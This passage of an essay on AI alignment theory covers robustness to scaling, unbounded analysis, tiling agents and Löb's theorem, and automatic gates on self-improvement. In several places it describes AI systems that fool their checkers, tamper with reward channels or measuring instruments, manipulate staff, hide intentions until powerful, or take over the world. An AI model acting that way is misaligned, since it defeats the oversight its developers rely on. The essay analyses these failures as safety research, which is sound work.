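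If the checker had improved by the same factor, it would miss one harmful plan in a million instead of one in a hundred, and the chance would still be about 0.1%. The danger here arises only because the checker did not improve as much.

This example supports Christiano, because the designers can specify how large a gap is acceptable. If they will tolerate a 1% risk per decision, the proposer may consider about 100 candidates with the original checker. The example also supports Yudkowsky, because a detector that counts candidates and stops the AI at 100 would be simple to build.

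However, the calculation assumes that the proposer picks its candidates without regard to the checker. A more capable proposer could learn what the checker overlooks and search there first. If its objective is a high mark from the checker, it is already searching for plans that fool the checker, since an undeserved high mark counts as much as a deserved one. An all-knowing proposer would need only one candidate to fool a checker that made mistakes. The designers could then no longer estimate the risk by counting candidates, and any fallible checker would be inadequate.

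Designers could try to keep the gap small by making the checker a copy of the proposer from one small training adjustment earlier. They would then only need to assume that a single adjustment does not make the model much better. That assumption could be wrong, because proposing and checking are different tasks, and training may improve a model faster at one than at the other. In the chemical plant, an adjustment that let the proposer consider ten times as many plans without improving the checker would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

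### Designs that work only if the AI is very capable

The omnipotence test gives the AI perfect knowledge, so it can't reveal that a design needs perfect knowledge to be safe. For example, Garrabrant's AI, which predicts people, takes only actions those people would approve of when its predictions are completely accurate, but it takes some actions that real people would reject when its predictions are less accurate. If the design stacks many predicted people together, the errors can multiply, and the AI may end up pursuing what looks like a random goal.

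For example, suppose a decision depends on a chain of 100 predictions, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the result. If each prediction has a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole chain is right 99% of the time. At 99% per prediction, the chain is right only 37% of the time. At 90%, it is right less than once in 30,000 attempts.

Accurate predictions may not be enough either. In a comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) discusses a "pseudo-genie", an AI that acts on predictions of its operators' answers instead of asking them. He is responding to the claim that it can fail catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong or if the version that really asks would fail too. Operators who have already dealt with 99 questions might answer the hundredth differently from operators who haven't, so a correct prediction of what the second group would say could still lead the AI to act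 wrongly.

A guard dog is mediocre at predicting what its owner wants. It may bite a police officer whom its owner would have let in. Owners train the dog to recognise the police, or keep it on a lead until someone decides what it should do. An AI could similarly fail safely by stopping to ask whenever it was unsure of a prediction, but only if it could tell when it was unsure.

Scaling down is in one way easier to deal with than scaling up, because designers can test the abilities an AI already has. If a component performs well above the level below which the whole system would fail, they have little reason to worry. But that level can be very high. To be 95% confident that a predictor errs less than once in 10,000 predictions, they would need about 30,000 test predictions in a row without a mistake.

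In 2022 Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, applied the idea of scaling down to safety methods as well as to AIs. He is suspicious of arguments that AI would be safe if researchers solved one particular problem, because these arguments often require a perfect solution. One such problem is interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a trained model. Researchers who understood everything inside a model could catch every dangerous plan before the model acted on it, but if their understanding were only very good, a dangerous plan might be in the part they had missed.

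Shimi makes the same criticism of the hope that an AI aligned with one person could solve for us the harder problem of many AIs serving many people. An AI that had fully learned what its user would value on reflection might be able to do this, but researchers may well first produce one that merely does what its user asks without killing them.

A commenter asked Shimi how any flawed approach could work. Shimi replied that a partial solution is different from a flawed one. Tools that could not explain a whole model might still be enough if researchers also had a mathematical account of deception and could use the tools to find what it described. Researchers can therefore respond to his criticism by looking for methods that are useful even when incomplete.

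### Partial proposals and limited ranges

Hardly any proposal meets standards this strict. Someone might drop a promising but flawed idea because it does not scale, when other people could have repaired it. Garrabrant says he wanted to explain a concept, not persuade anyone to reject designs. He accepts that people may have to depend on AI systems that are not very robust and be careful not to push them too far, but he thinks they should at least realise that they are doing so. He worries about such designs partly because he believes AI is early on a curve that will rise steeply before it levels off, so much stronger versions could arrive quickly.

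The objection is fair if designers use the tests to decide which ideas to discard. No known proposal for an off switch has all the properties that Soares and colleagues want, so discarding every proposal that fails would leave nothing to work on. The tests are more useful for finding the conditions under which a proposal fails. The designers of the chemical plant would learn that their checker is adequate for up to 100 candidates from a proposer that does not study its mistakes, and they could use it within those limits.

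Another objection comes from the study of complex systems, where properties that seem independent of scale usually hold across only some orders of magnitude. An ant can carry several times its own weight, but an ant the size of a horse would struggle to stand, because as an animal gets longer, its weight grows faster than the strength of its legs. An AI design that stayed safe through a hundredfold increase in power might likewise fail after a millionfold increase.

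This is a good reason to distrust claims that a design will be safe at any scale, and supporters of the tests can accept it. *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on an essay by Yudkowsky, lists among Yudkowsky's main claims that safety strategies that work on weak general AIs will not work on powerful ones. Designers can still try to find out what would make a design fail. For instance, someone who confines an AI that only answers questions to a sealed computer may be able to argue that it is safe at any level of intelligence as long as the confinement holds. Other people can then look for flaws in that specific assumption.

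It is also unclear what designers should measure in orders of magnitude. In a comment on another Arbital claim, Christiano (2015) asks whether "arbitrarily powerful" covers a very dumb search with enormous computing power, or whether the search must be efficient too. In the chemical plant example, a thousand times the computing power would let the same proposer consider a thousand times as many candidates, which a limit of 100 would prevent. A more efficient proposer might find the checker's mistakes within its first 10 candidates, so the limit would not help.

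Designers could choose a finite standard instead of omnipotence, but it might still have to be very high. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* expects that people will eventually be able to build an AI that matches 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together at 100 times human speed. With about 8 billion people in the world, that is roughly 125,000 times the thinking that all of humanity does. Such an AI would still not be omniscient, so a safety measure that relied on the speed of light, or on a code no physical computer could break, might hold against it but fail the omnipotence test. Most of the measures in this debate rely on much weaker limits, such as how quickly staff can react, and an AI of that kind would exceed those as easily as an omnipotent one.

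### Models whose behaviour nobody wrote

Yudkowsky asks designers whose AI fails the test why they did not write different code. The question assumes that programmers chose how the AI makes decisions. The developers of a trained model write its training program, select its data and rewards, and write the software that connects it to its tools, but they do not write its parameters. If they learned that the model would do harm with more power, they could not find the responsible line of code and delete it.

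They could reasonably ask instead why they did not train the model differently, but they can't predict the effect of a change in training as well as a programmer can predict the effect of editing a rule. Yudkowsky expects training to produce a system that only partly minimises its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and that behaves strangely on some inputs that look normal. Anyone applying the omnipotence test has to follow the design's own rule for choosing actions, and there may be nobody who can say what that rule is for a trained model.

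An AI system may not even have an overall goal. Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives* gives the example of a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each network has its own objective, but the essay argues that the combined system need not have an explicitly defined goal. It defends talking about such systems as if they were people, as a metaphor that is common and useful in computer science. The question of what the combined system would do with unlimited power may therefore have no definite answer.

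Chess shows how much depends on how developers build a system. Unlike the program that would bribe its opponent, a neural network trained only to play good chess just takes in a position and outputs a move. In the comments on *without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, one participant argues that a system trained solely on chess will not consider anything outside the game. Another view in the same discussion is that narrow training could still produce goals about the wider world, just as people who discovered that they were living in a simulation might start to care about what its operators did. The first participant allows that this could happen with some very particular training in mathematics, perhaps using real-world data or problems in which the AI studies itself. The omnipotence test does not answer this question about training, so designers would have to settle it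 before applying the test to the chess network.

Omnipotence is hard to define for a language model. If it means unlimited power to act, the model keeps its parameters and every command it gives succeeds. Developers can partly imitate this by connecting the model to a simulated computer network in which every password works. Unlimited knowledge is harder to imitate. Developers can put new facts into the model's input, which has limited room, or train them into its parameters. But the same parameters determine how the model behaves, so further training may change both which facts it has and what it does with them. The test is meant to change an AI's knowledge but not its code, and the two can't be cleanly separated in a trained model.

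Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions the picture of AI behind such thought experiments. He writes that studies of superintelligence have typically treated an AI as the mind of a rational agent with a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He finds present AI systems quite unlike minds and proposes to study the research and development that produces them. Designers who accept this could still use a version of the omnipotence test by asking what would happen if each stage of that process succeeded far beyond their expectations. For example, a company that trains a model to get high ratings from customers can ask what the most highly rated model possible would be like.

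Developers can also search for bad behaviour directly. Christiano has proposed training an adversary, a system that looks for inputs that would make a model behave unacceptably, and then penalising that behaviour. An adversary would struggle to produce an input that convinces a capable model it has unlimited power. In a relaxed version of the proposal, the adversary only has to describe a type of input, such as "one that proves nobody can stop you". A more capable version of the model then inspects the original and works out whether the original would misbehave on such an input. This comes close to running the omnipotence test on a trained model, but it works only if the more capable version can reason correctly about the original, so it needs robustness to relative scale.

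Some people doubt that anyone needs to know how a model would behave with unlimited power. They expect developers to extend AI systems' responsibilities in steps, from short coding tasks to an intern's work, then to managing teams, and perhaps one day to governing a town. They argue that a model that behaved well at every step and turned on people only once it ruled the world would have to hide its intentions perfectly throughout, even though it did nothing else perfectly. They consider this logically possible but highly unlikely.

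This reasoning does not cover models that become dangerous without ever having hidden anything, as the agent with a fixed reward for shutdown did once manipulating its staff became easy enough. It also assumes that each step is small. The speed of progress is in dispute, and Christiano's view may have shifted. In the discussion of *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a commenter reports a recent conversation in which Christiano put the chance of a slow take-off, by his own definition of slow, at only 40%. (A take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) This report is second-hand. Rapid progress overall would give developers less time to watch each step before the next, though it would not mean that one part of a system outruns the others.

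## Unbounded analysis and how it is done

A program that lists every possible route for a van driver is easy to write, though no computer could run it in time to be useful. For other problems, nobody knows how to write the program, however large the computer. Researchers use unbounded analysis mainly to find problems of this second kind and work out what idea is missing.

### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

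In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. But in chess, he thought, no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent is free to reply in any way.

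Claude Shannon described a solution to chess in 1950. A program can search every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until each line of play ends. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The program then works backwards from the endings to find the best first move.

A smaller game shows how this works. Two players take turns removing one or two coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. With one or two coins left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player to move loses, because any move leaves one or two coins for the opponent. With four left, the player to move can take one coin, leave three, and win. The program can handle an opponent who chooses freely, which Poe thought no mechanism could do, because it has an answer ready for every reply.

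No computer could finish this search for chess, so Shannon went on to describe programs that look only a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning, for example by counting the pieces. Forty-seven years after Shannon's paper, in 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programmers needed several new ideas to get there, including alpha-beta pruning, in which a program stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it already has.

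During those 47 years, programmers knew what they were trying to compute but had no fast enough way to do it. Poe did not know what to compute, so a bigger machine would not have helped him. Any program that runs on an ordinary computer would also run on an unlimited one, so if people cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they cannot solve it with less, and they lack understanding of the problem. Yudkowsky thinks Shannon had an easier time than Poe mostly because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had by then worked out what computation is.

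In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) draw a lesson about safety from the same history, arguing that it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess program's shortcuts without understanding the full search. Counting pieces, for example, is a sensible shortcut only because the side with more pieces usually does better in the lines of play the program has no time to examine.

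### A diamond-making program

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares uses this reasoning to choose research problems, asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. For example, he asks what program a Jupiter-sized computer, connected to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, should run if its only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. He defines diamond as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and he ignores any damage the computer does in getting the carbon.

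Programmers know how to solve some tasks by brute force, or trying every possibility. Soares imagines an indestructible box that displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A program like AIXI, but limited to hypotheses about the box up to some length, could learn to give high-scoring answers. The same method would work for a box that asked questions about a conversation.

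The box has to be indestructible because the program picks whichever plan gets the highest score. If the program could open the box, that plan would very likely be to open it and make it show the maximum score forever.

Making diamond takes three steps, which Soares calls a wildly simplified sketch:

1. Build a model of the world from observations.
2. Use the model to predict what would happen under each possible plan.
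3. Rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain, and carry out the plan that leads to the best one.

Brute force completes only part of the first step. The computer can search for the programs that best reproduce everything its cameras and instruments have recorded. It can run each of those programs to find which observations it predicts, but it cannot identify which part of the program represents a carbon atom.

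Someone who loads a saved game in an unknown file format faces a similar difficulty. If the screen shows the player's gold, they can read off the amount. If it doesn't, the amount is somewhere in the file, but they don't know which bytes to look at. A reward is like gold shown on the screen, because every hypothesis has to predict it as part of its output. The amount of diamond in the world is not part of the output, so the computer would have to find it inside the hypothesis.

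Designers could add an instrument that measures the amount of diamond and use its reading as the score. That would make the problem solvable by brute force again, but the computer would then be maximising the reading, which it could do by tampering with the instrument.

Soares and Fallenstein call the underlying problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a description of the world treats as existing. The programmers state the goal in terms of atoms and bonds, and the computer has to find those things in a model that may not be organised around them. It could also lose track of them when its model changes. It might start with a model made of atoms, then discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and later move to a model made of quantum fields. Its definition of diamond would have to refer to the same stuff throughout.

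Soares says that the second and third steps cannot yet be done by brute force either. Prediction is difficult partly because the computer belongs to the world it is modelling. If its program is deterministic, it will carry out only one plan, so to compare plans it has to work out what would happen if it did something it will not do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Betrayal looks best if the program imagines changing its own move while the copy's move stays the same, but that comparison includes outcomes that can't occur, because the copy always makes the same move.

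Soares was describing the state of knowledge in 2015. His example shows that a definition as exact as that of diamond, even combined with unlimited computing power, is not enough to give a computer a goal in the world. Human goals such as "flourishing" would be harder because nobody has an exact definition of them.

### Treating prediction as cheap

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes as johnswentworth, gives another version of the argument in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020). The hard parts of a problem determine the overall shape of the plan, so it makes sense to find them first. For example, someone planning to drive from New York to Los Angeles thinks about which roads to take and hardly at all about petrol stations, because there are plenty of them, but in an electric car they would have to plan the trip around charging stations.

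Wentworth treats computing power and data as plentiful because both are growing quickly. With enough of both, researchers basically know how to make the best possible predictions, by approximating Solomonoff's method. He therefore assumes such predictions are readily available and asks what would still go wrong. He doesn't expect anyone to build such a predictor, but he expects the remaining failures to be the hard ones.

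Suppose a company wants to hire people who will do good work, and it has a perfect predictor of the ratings that managers will give each applicant after a year. If managers favour people who resemble them, the predictor will predict higher ratings for those people. The company still has to work out how ratings relate to good work, and better prediction won't help with that. Wentworth observes that data scientists see this problem all the time, and that they rarely meet a client who needs only predictive power and already has the right data.

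Wentworth assumes unlimited data as well as unlimited computation. Data can settle questions that computing power cannot, so a problem that remains when both are unlimited is a better candidate for a hard problem than one that remains when only computing power is unlimited.

In a comment below the essay, Wentworth describes the method as problem relaxation: removing a constraint from a problem, solving the easier version, and using that solution as a guide to the original. A driver who wants a short route between two towns could ignore the roads and measure the straight-line distance. If that distance is 10 kilometres and the driver has found a route of 10.5, no other route can save more than half a kilometre.

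Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem can never be harder, and if it seems harder, somebody has made a mistake. Wentworth uses this to answer John Maxwell, a commenter who pointed out that some failures might come from a quirk of one particular infinite algorithm. Wentworth agrees that a failure of Solomonoff's method does not show that a problem is hard, because people with unlimited computation can still use a simpler method if it works. A problem is a good candidate for being hard only if nobody knows any way to solve it with unlimited data and computation.

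The conclusions of unbounded analysis depend on how thoroughly people have looked for solutions. When nobody knows how to solve a problem even with unlimited computation, the problem may be deep, or few people may have tried.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, adds that an infinite algorithm is a good starting point for finding a finite one, and is often easier to discover. For example, trying every possible setting of a neural network's parameters is a simpler idea than backpropagation, which developers use to work out how to adjust the parameters.

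### Four reasons for working this way

Yudkowsky gives four reasons why research on AI alignment has relied so much on unbounded analysis.

One benefit of unbounded analysis is that it lets people deal with a confusion in the simplest setting where it occurs. Shannon's outline would have been a better way to change Poe's mind than Deep Blue's code, which was far more complicated. Yudkowsky also imagines a philosopher who writes about the "ideal goodness" of a chess move and gives it a Greek letter, but never says what determines it. If the philosopher tried to write the program, he would get stuck at the part that computes goodness. Asking for a program that would run on an unlimited computer exposes this gap without anyone having to write code to display the board.

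His next reason is that an exact specification makes it easier to agree on consequences. When people pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, its supporters couldn't reply that they had meant something else.

He also suggests that more capable systems may behave more like the ideal. To a human observer, early chess programs had odd habits caused by their particular algorithms, while modern ones seem to just play good moves. This is the most speculative of the four, since chess has a fixed and exact goal that every strong program shares. Two powerful AI systems with different goals might both lack odd habits and still behave quite differently.

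The last reason is that the programs researchers could run were poorly suited to the problems they wanted to study. No AI program at the time could reason freely about rewriting itself, for instance, so researchers had to study that on paper. This reason is weaker now that researchers can observe some of what they previously had to imagine. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built on language models that write code, revise their own prompts and propose changes to their own components, although these systems are still less capable than the ones the theory is about.

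Soares also argues from history. Church and Turing worked out a theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov put probability theory on firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. Soares also says that DeepMind's founders saw a theoretical account of how to solve reinforcement learning in principle as one sign that the time was right to start work on general AI. But these examples are all successes, and he does not compare them with theories that led nowhere. Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice has often come before theory, and argue only that some insights have to come before practice when mistakes could kill people.

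### Two ways it goes wrong

Nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes that would show up at once in a program that could be run can go unnoticed. Yudkowsky describes two such mistakes.

Researchers can simplify away the part of the problem that confused them. The rest is easy to solve, but they learn nothing from solving it. Yudkowsky considers a paper that is too easy to write a warning sign of this mistake. He advises researchers to state exactly what they left out and add it as a new requirement that any solution must meet.

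They can also hide the difficult part in an undefined term. AIXI, for example, has no way to represent an action that would alter or destroy its own hardware. Someone might claim to fix this with a formula such as

$$\text{value of an action} = \text{expected reward} + R,$$

where $R$ stands for the value of everything the action does to the agent itself. The formula looks complete, but nobody has said how to compute $R$, so nobody could write the program even for an unlimited computer. The philosopher's Greek letter for the goodness of a chess move has the same defect.

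The problem of how an AI can trust its own successor shows how researchers try to avoid the first mistake, and how much progress they can make by doing so.

### Trusting a successor

An AI that can rewrite itself, or build another AI, has to decide whether the new version will still pursue the right goals. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve building other agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals. They call this tiling, because the design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

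With unlimited computing power, the obvious answer is for the agent to simulate its successor exactly, in every situation the successor might meet, and build it only if it always behaves well. But the agent would have to be larger than the successor, so each generation would be smaller than the last. The agent would also already know everything the successor was going to do. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the successor would therefore be no smarter than the agent, and that agents have most reason to build successors that are smarter.

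Researchers therefore require that a solution allow for an agent that cannot predict exactly what its successor will do. This requirement is called the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Deep Blue's programmers were in a similar position. They could not predict its exact moves, since that would have required playing chess as well as it did, but they had good reason to expect that it would try to win.

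#### Trust by proof

A better answer uses logic. Suppose an agent runs a dam and may open or close a gate only after it has proved that doing so is safe. It does its proofs in a formal system $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It now wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system $T$. It can't list the successor's future actions, but it could try to reason like this:

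1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in $T$ that the action is safe.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

This is the kind of general reasoning that the Vingean principle requires, because it doesn't depend on how fast the successor is or which proofs it finds. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the agent has to affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make, rather than check a single one.

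The second step fails because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write $T \vdash \varphi$ for "$T$ proves the sentence $\varphi$". Since $T$ includes arithmetic, it can encode its own proofs as numbers and express statements about them, so let $\Box\varphi$ be the sentence inside $T$ that says "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The theorem is:

$$\text{If } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

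In words, if $T$ can prove that a proof of $\varphi$ would make $\varphi$ true, then $T$ can already prove $\varphi$.

For the dam, let $\varphi$ be "opening gate 7 is safe". For the second step, the agent must prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if it can prove that opening gate 7 is safe. It can therefore trust its successor's proofs only for actions it could have proved safe itself, and it would have to go through them one at a time. If $T$ proved the second step for all actions at once, $T$ would also prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates in a storm.

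The agent also cannot fall back on proving that its successor will never find a proof that a dangerous action is safe. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so showing that $T$ does not prove some particular sentence would show that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

#### Why the theorem holds

According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the theorem follows from three conditions together with sentences that refer to themselves. The conditions are that if $T$ proves something, it also proves that it does; that $T$ knows its proofs can be combined, so that proofs of "if A then B" and of A give a proof of B; and that $T$ can prove the first condition about itself, in the form $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$. Gödel's methods provide a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent, in $T$,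 to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Now suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If $\psi$ has a proof, so does "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$", because the two are equivalent. "$T$ proves $\psi$" has a proof as well. Combining these gives a proof of $\varphi$. All of this reasoning can take place inside $T$, so $T \vdash (\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$.
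2. Together with the supposition, this gives $T \vdash (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$.
3. But $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$ is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T \vdash \psi$.
4. $T$ therefore also proves $\Box\psi$, and by line 2 it proves $\varphi$.

The agent at the dam could search forever without finding the proof it needs, because no such proof exists in $T$ if $T$ is consistent. Unbounded analysis is meant to produce results like this, where a shortage of computing power can't be the explanation. Logicians have also proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited time and memory, so the difficulty remains in bounded systems.

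#### Weaker successors and other logics

The agent can get round the theorem by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor. If we add to $T$ the axiom that everything $T$ proves is true, an agent using the new system can approve a successor that uses $T$. But that successor can approve only one that uses a still weaker system, so a self-improving AI would have to rely on weaker logic each time it made itself faster. An agent that started with ten layers of such axioms could hand over to a successor only ten times.

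Designers could also forbid the machine to rewrite certain parts of its code, which *Paradoxes of rational agency* mentions as one possibility. Or they could change the logic the machine uses. The same paper proposes replacing truth with a weaker notion of what a system may assert, and *Löb-Safe Logics* presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics* argues for this change on the grounds that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once they contain sentences that refer to themselves.

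### Where the tiling problem stands now

Abram Demski has done most to keep this research going. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he wrote that he was the only past tiling researcher he knew of who still worked on it. Someone who appears to be Demski replied in the discussion below that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, and that proving every single action safe now seems to him a worse aim than proving useful properties of the system as a whole.

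The alternative is an agent that compares expected values. It only has to expect that leaving its successor alone will turn out at least as well as changing it, and does not need a proof that the successor is always right. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that many of the obstacles from logic carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability. But *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches proofs that certain agents would have no reason to modify themselves.

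Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. Agents that don't do this often have a reason to change themselves. Suppose an agent wants to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but retaliating would leave it worse off. If it would drop the threat once the attack had happened, it would do better to rewrite itself beforehand into an agent that carries out its threats.

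In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all situations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. They do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later version of itself.

In another version, the agent chooses each response separately. This is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, red is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 dollars and green is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 dollars. So it presses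 red both times and gets 5 dollars instead of 10. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into the version that plans everything at once.

Demski and colleagues therefore need further assumptions before they can prove that this agent does not modify itself. One is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. Another is that, as the Vingean principle requires, the agent knows which decision rule it will follow later but not which actions the rule will pick. The most demanding assumption is that the agent's estimate of how well it will choose is at least as high as if it had already worked out the best choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes that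 the agent's error need only shrink to zero on average as it learns.

These theorems would not make an AI safe on their own, because an agent with a harmful goal could meet all the assumptions and would then preserve that goal. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and expect even an improved version to be "woefully unrealistic". The project was still going in January 2026, when an update appeared.

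#### Evidence instead of proof

Developers of self-improving systems have mostly stopped requiring proof that a change is an improvement. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a Gödel machine, an AI changes its own code only after finding such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) drops this requirement as impractical. Its system starts from one coding agent, produces modified versions, tests them, and archives those that still work and can still edit code.

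Tests can mislead, so a system that makes thousands of changes will sometimes accept a bad one by chance. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit this risk over the system's whole life. For example, designers who will accept a 5% chance of ever approving a change that is not an improvement could allow a 2.5% risk for the first change, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving it so that the total never exceeds 5%. The guarantee covers only improvement on the measure the designers chose, and it holds only if the tests meet the statistical assumptions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise offers only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, on the grounds that Löb's theorem rules out full certification.

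Moser and colleagues prove that a similar difficulty affects any automatic check on self-improvement. They consider a gate, a program that examines each proposed update and must always finish with a yes or a no. Ideally it would accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and a program that outputs 1 counts as better. Someone can then propose an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must therefore either accept an update that is no improvement or reject one that is. Letting the gate make random choices does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

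Designers can still be cautious, since a gate that rejects everything never makes the first kind of mistake. But the theorem means they can't also be sure of accepting every improvement.

Moser and colleagues' finding that the guarantees return when computation is limited does not contradict Wentworth's rule that removing a limit never makes a problem harder. The rule applies when people remove a limit from whoever is solving the problem. In the unlimited case, the proposed updates can also run for any length of time, so they can include a copy of the gate. Giving the programs under examination this freedom creates a different and harder problem.

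In the limited case, the gate runs each of a fixed number of candidates for a fixed time and picks one that scores better than the current program. It can do this without error, but the score covers only what happens within that time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises this limited score and lowers the true one. An update could do slightly better during the first hour, which the score covers, and slightly worse in every hour after that. The gate would approve one such update after another, and each approval would be correct by the limited score.

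## Does assuming unlimited computation point research the wrong way?

Soares chose research problems by asking what people still could not solve even if they had a computer the size of Jupiter. When he published his essay in July 2015, some readers objected that this method would draw researchers towards problems that only such a computer would have.

### The debate under Soares's essay

In the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, Jacob Cannell suggests that unlimited computing power may make the problem harder. A computer with that much power would model the world far into the future, where the possibilities multiply, and its designers would have to say how good each one is. Cannell would start with a small model and simple values and let both grow together. He argues that this must be possible because children learn that way, and human DNA has no room for a full set of adult values.

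Soares replies that people can always leave extra computing power unused, so having more cannot make the problem harder. Cannell answers that he meant harder for the people who must find the right algorithm. For example, some video games can have an enormous world because the program computes only the part the player can see. Someone with an unlimited computer would simulate the whole world and have no reason to think of this shortcut.

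Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, grants that extra power may not make the problem literally harder, but says that assuming it might "direct your attention towards wrong parts of the search space". Suppose someone has £20 to spend on a birthday present. If we give them unlimited money, they can still buy anything that costs £20, so the task is no harder in Soares's sense. But they may spend their time looking at sports cars, and what they learn will not help someone who has only £20.

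Sotala's example is the difficulty of telling a diamond-making program what carbon is. Researchers ask what happens when the AI finds that its one true model has no carbon atoms among its basic objects. Sotala suspects they frame the problem this way because they think of intelligence as something like AIXI, which has enough computation to use a single model that derives everything from the smallest particles. A limited system has no single true model and switches between several, as a doctor treats the heart as a pump and thinks about molecules only when choosing a drug. Sotala would therefore ask how to make sure that the AI connects the particles in its detailed model to the carbon atoms in its simpler one, and keeps judging outcomes by the carbon atoms whichever model it uses. He expects developers to solve this anyway, because any general AI will need to connect its models.

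Sotala's version is easier to work on, but part of the original problem remains. An AI has to connect its models to predict well, so developers have a strong reason to get that right. But an AI can predict well without having the goal its designers intended, so developers could connect the models correctly and still fail to attach the goal to the right thing.

#### Approximations and experiments

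Cannell also objects to what he sees as a search for exact solutions. He compares machine learning to computer graphics, where programmers combine many special-case approximations and judge them by trying them out, because the trade-offs are too complicated to analyse formally. Soares answers that he does not expect exact solutions either, and that even AIXI never works out its environment exactly.

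Soares gives the example of the expert systems of the 1970s, which used many improvised rules to reason from databases of logical sentences. Judea Pearl and others later developed probabilistic graphical models, which show which uncertain facts depend on which others, and made a whole class of those rules obsolete. Before that, the designers of expert systems could have said that nothing tidier would ever work because the world is uncertain and full of special cases. Soares thinks AI is still missing some ideas like these models.

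Cannell gives a different history. He says that graphical models quickly replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that hand-made systems dominated robotics, vision and speech recognition for decades until neural networks displaced most of them. The networks were more complicated than the systems they replaced, but their complexity came from training rather than from programmers.

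Cannell proposes replacing theory with early safety tests on perhaps 100 childlike AIs, then spreading the safest designs as the population grows and becomes more intelligent. A commenter called Manfred objects with the example of an AI that wants stamps. While it is childlike, it can only buy them. Once it is as clever as a person, it might take a job, steal money or buy a printing press, and a far more capable version might take over the world to turn it into stamps. Manfred's objection uses the same reasoning as the omnipotence test. Many different sets of preferences lead to the same good behaviour when an AI has few options, so tests at that stage cannot show which set it has.

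Cannell would deal with this by testing AIs in detailed virtual worlds that offer a wide range of actions, without letting them know they have creators. Manfred accepts this approach for self-driving cars but doubts that anyone could build a virtual world good enough for an AI that will do physics research or disrupt an economy.

Another suggestion, apparently from Eli Sennesh, is to combine theory with limited computation by stating safety as a function of the AI's speed and memory. Designers might prove, for instance, that a design becomes less certain of its goals as its resources grow, and so acts more cautiously until people have trained it further. Sennesh hopes for such a result but does not prove one.

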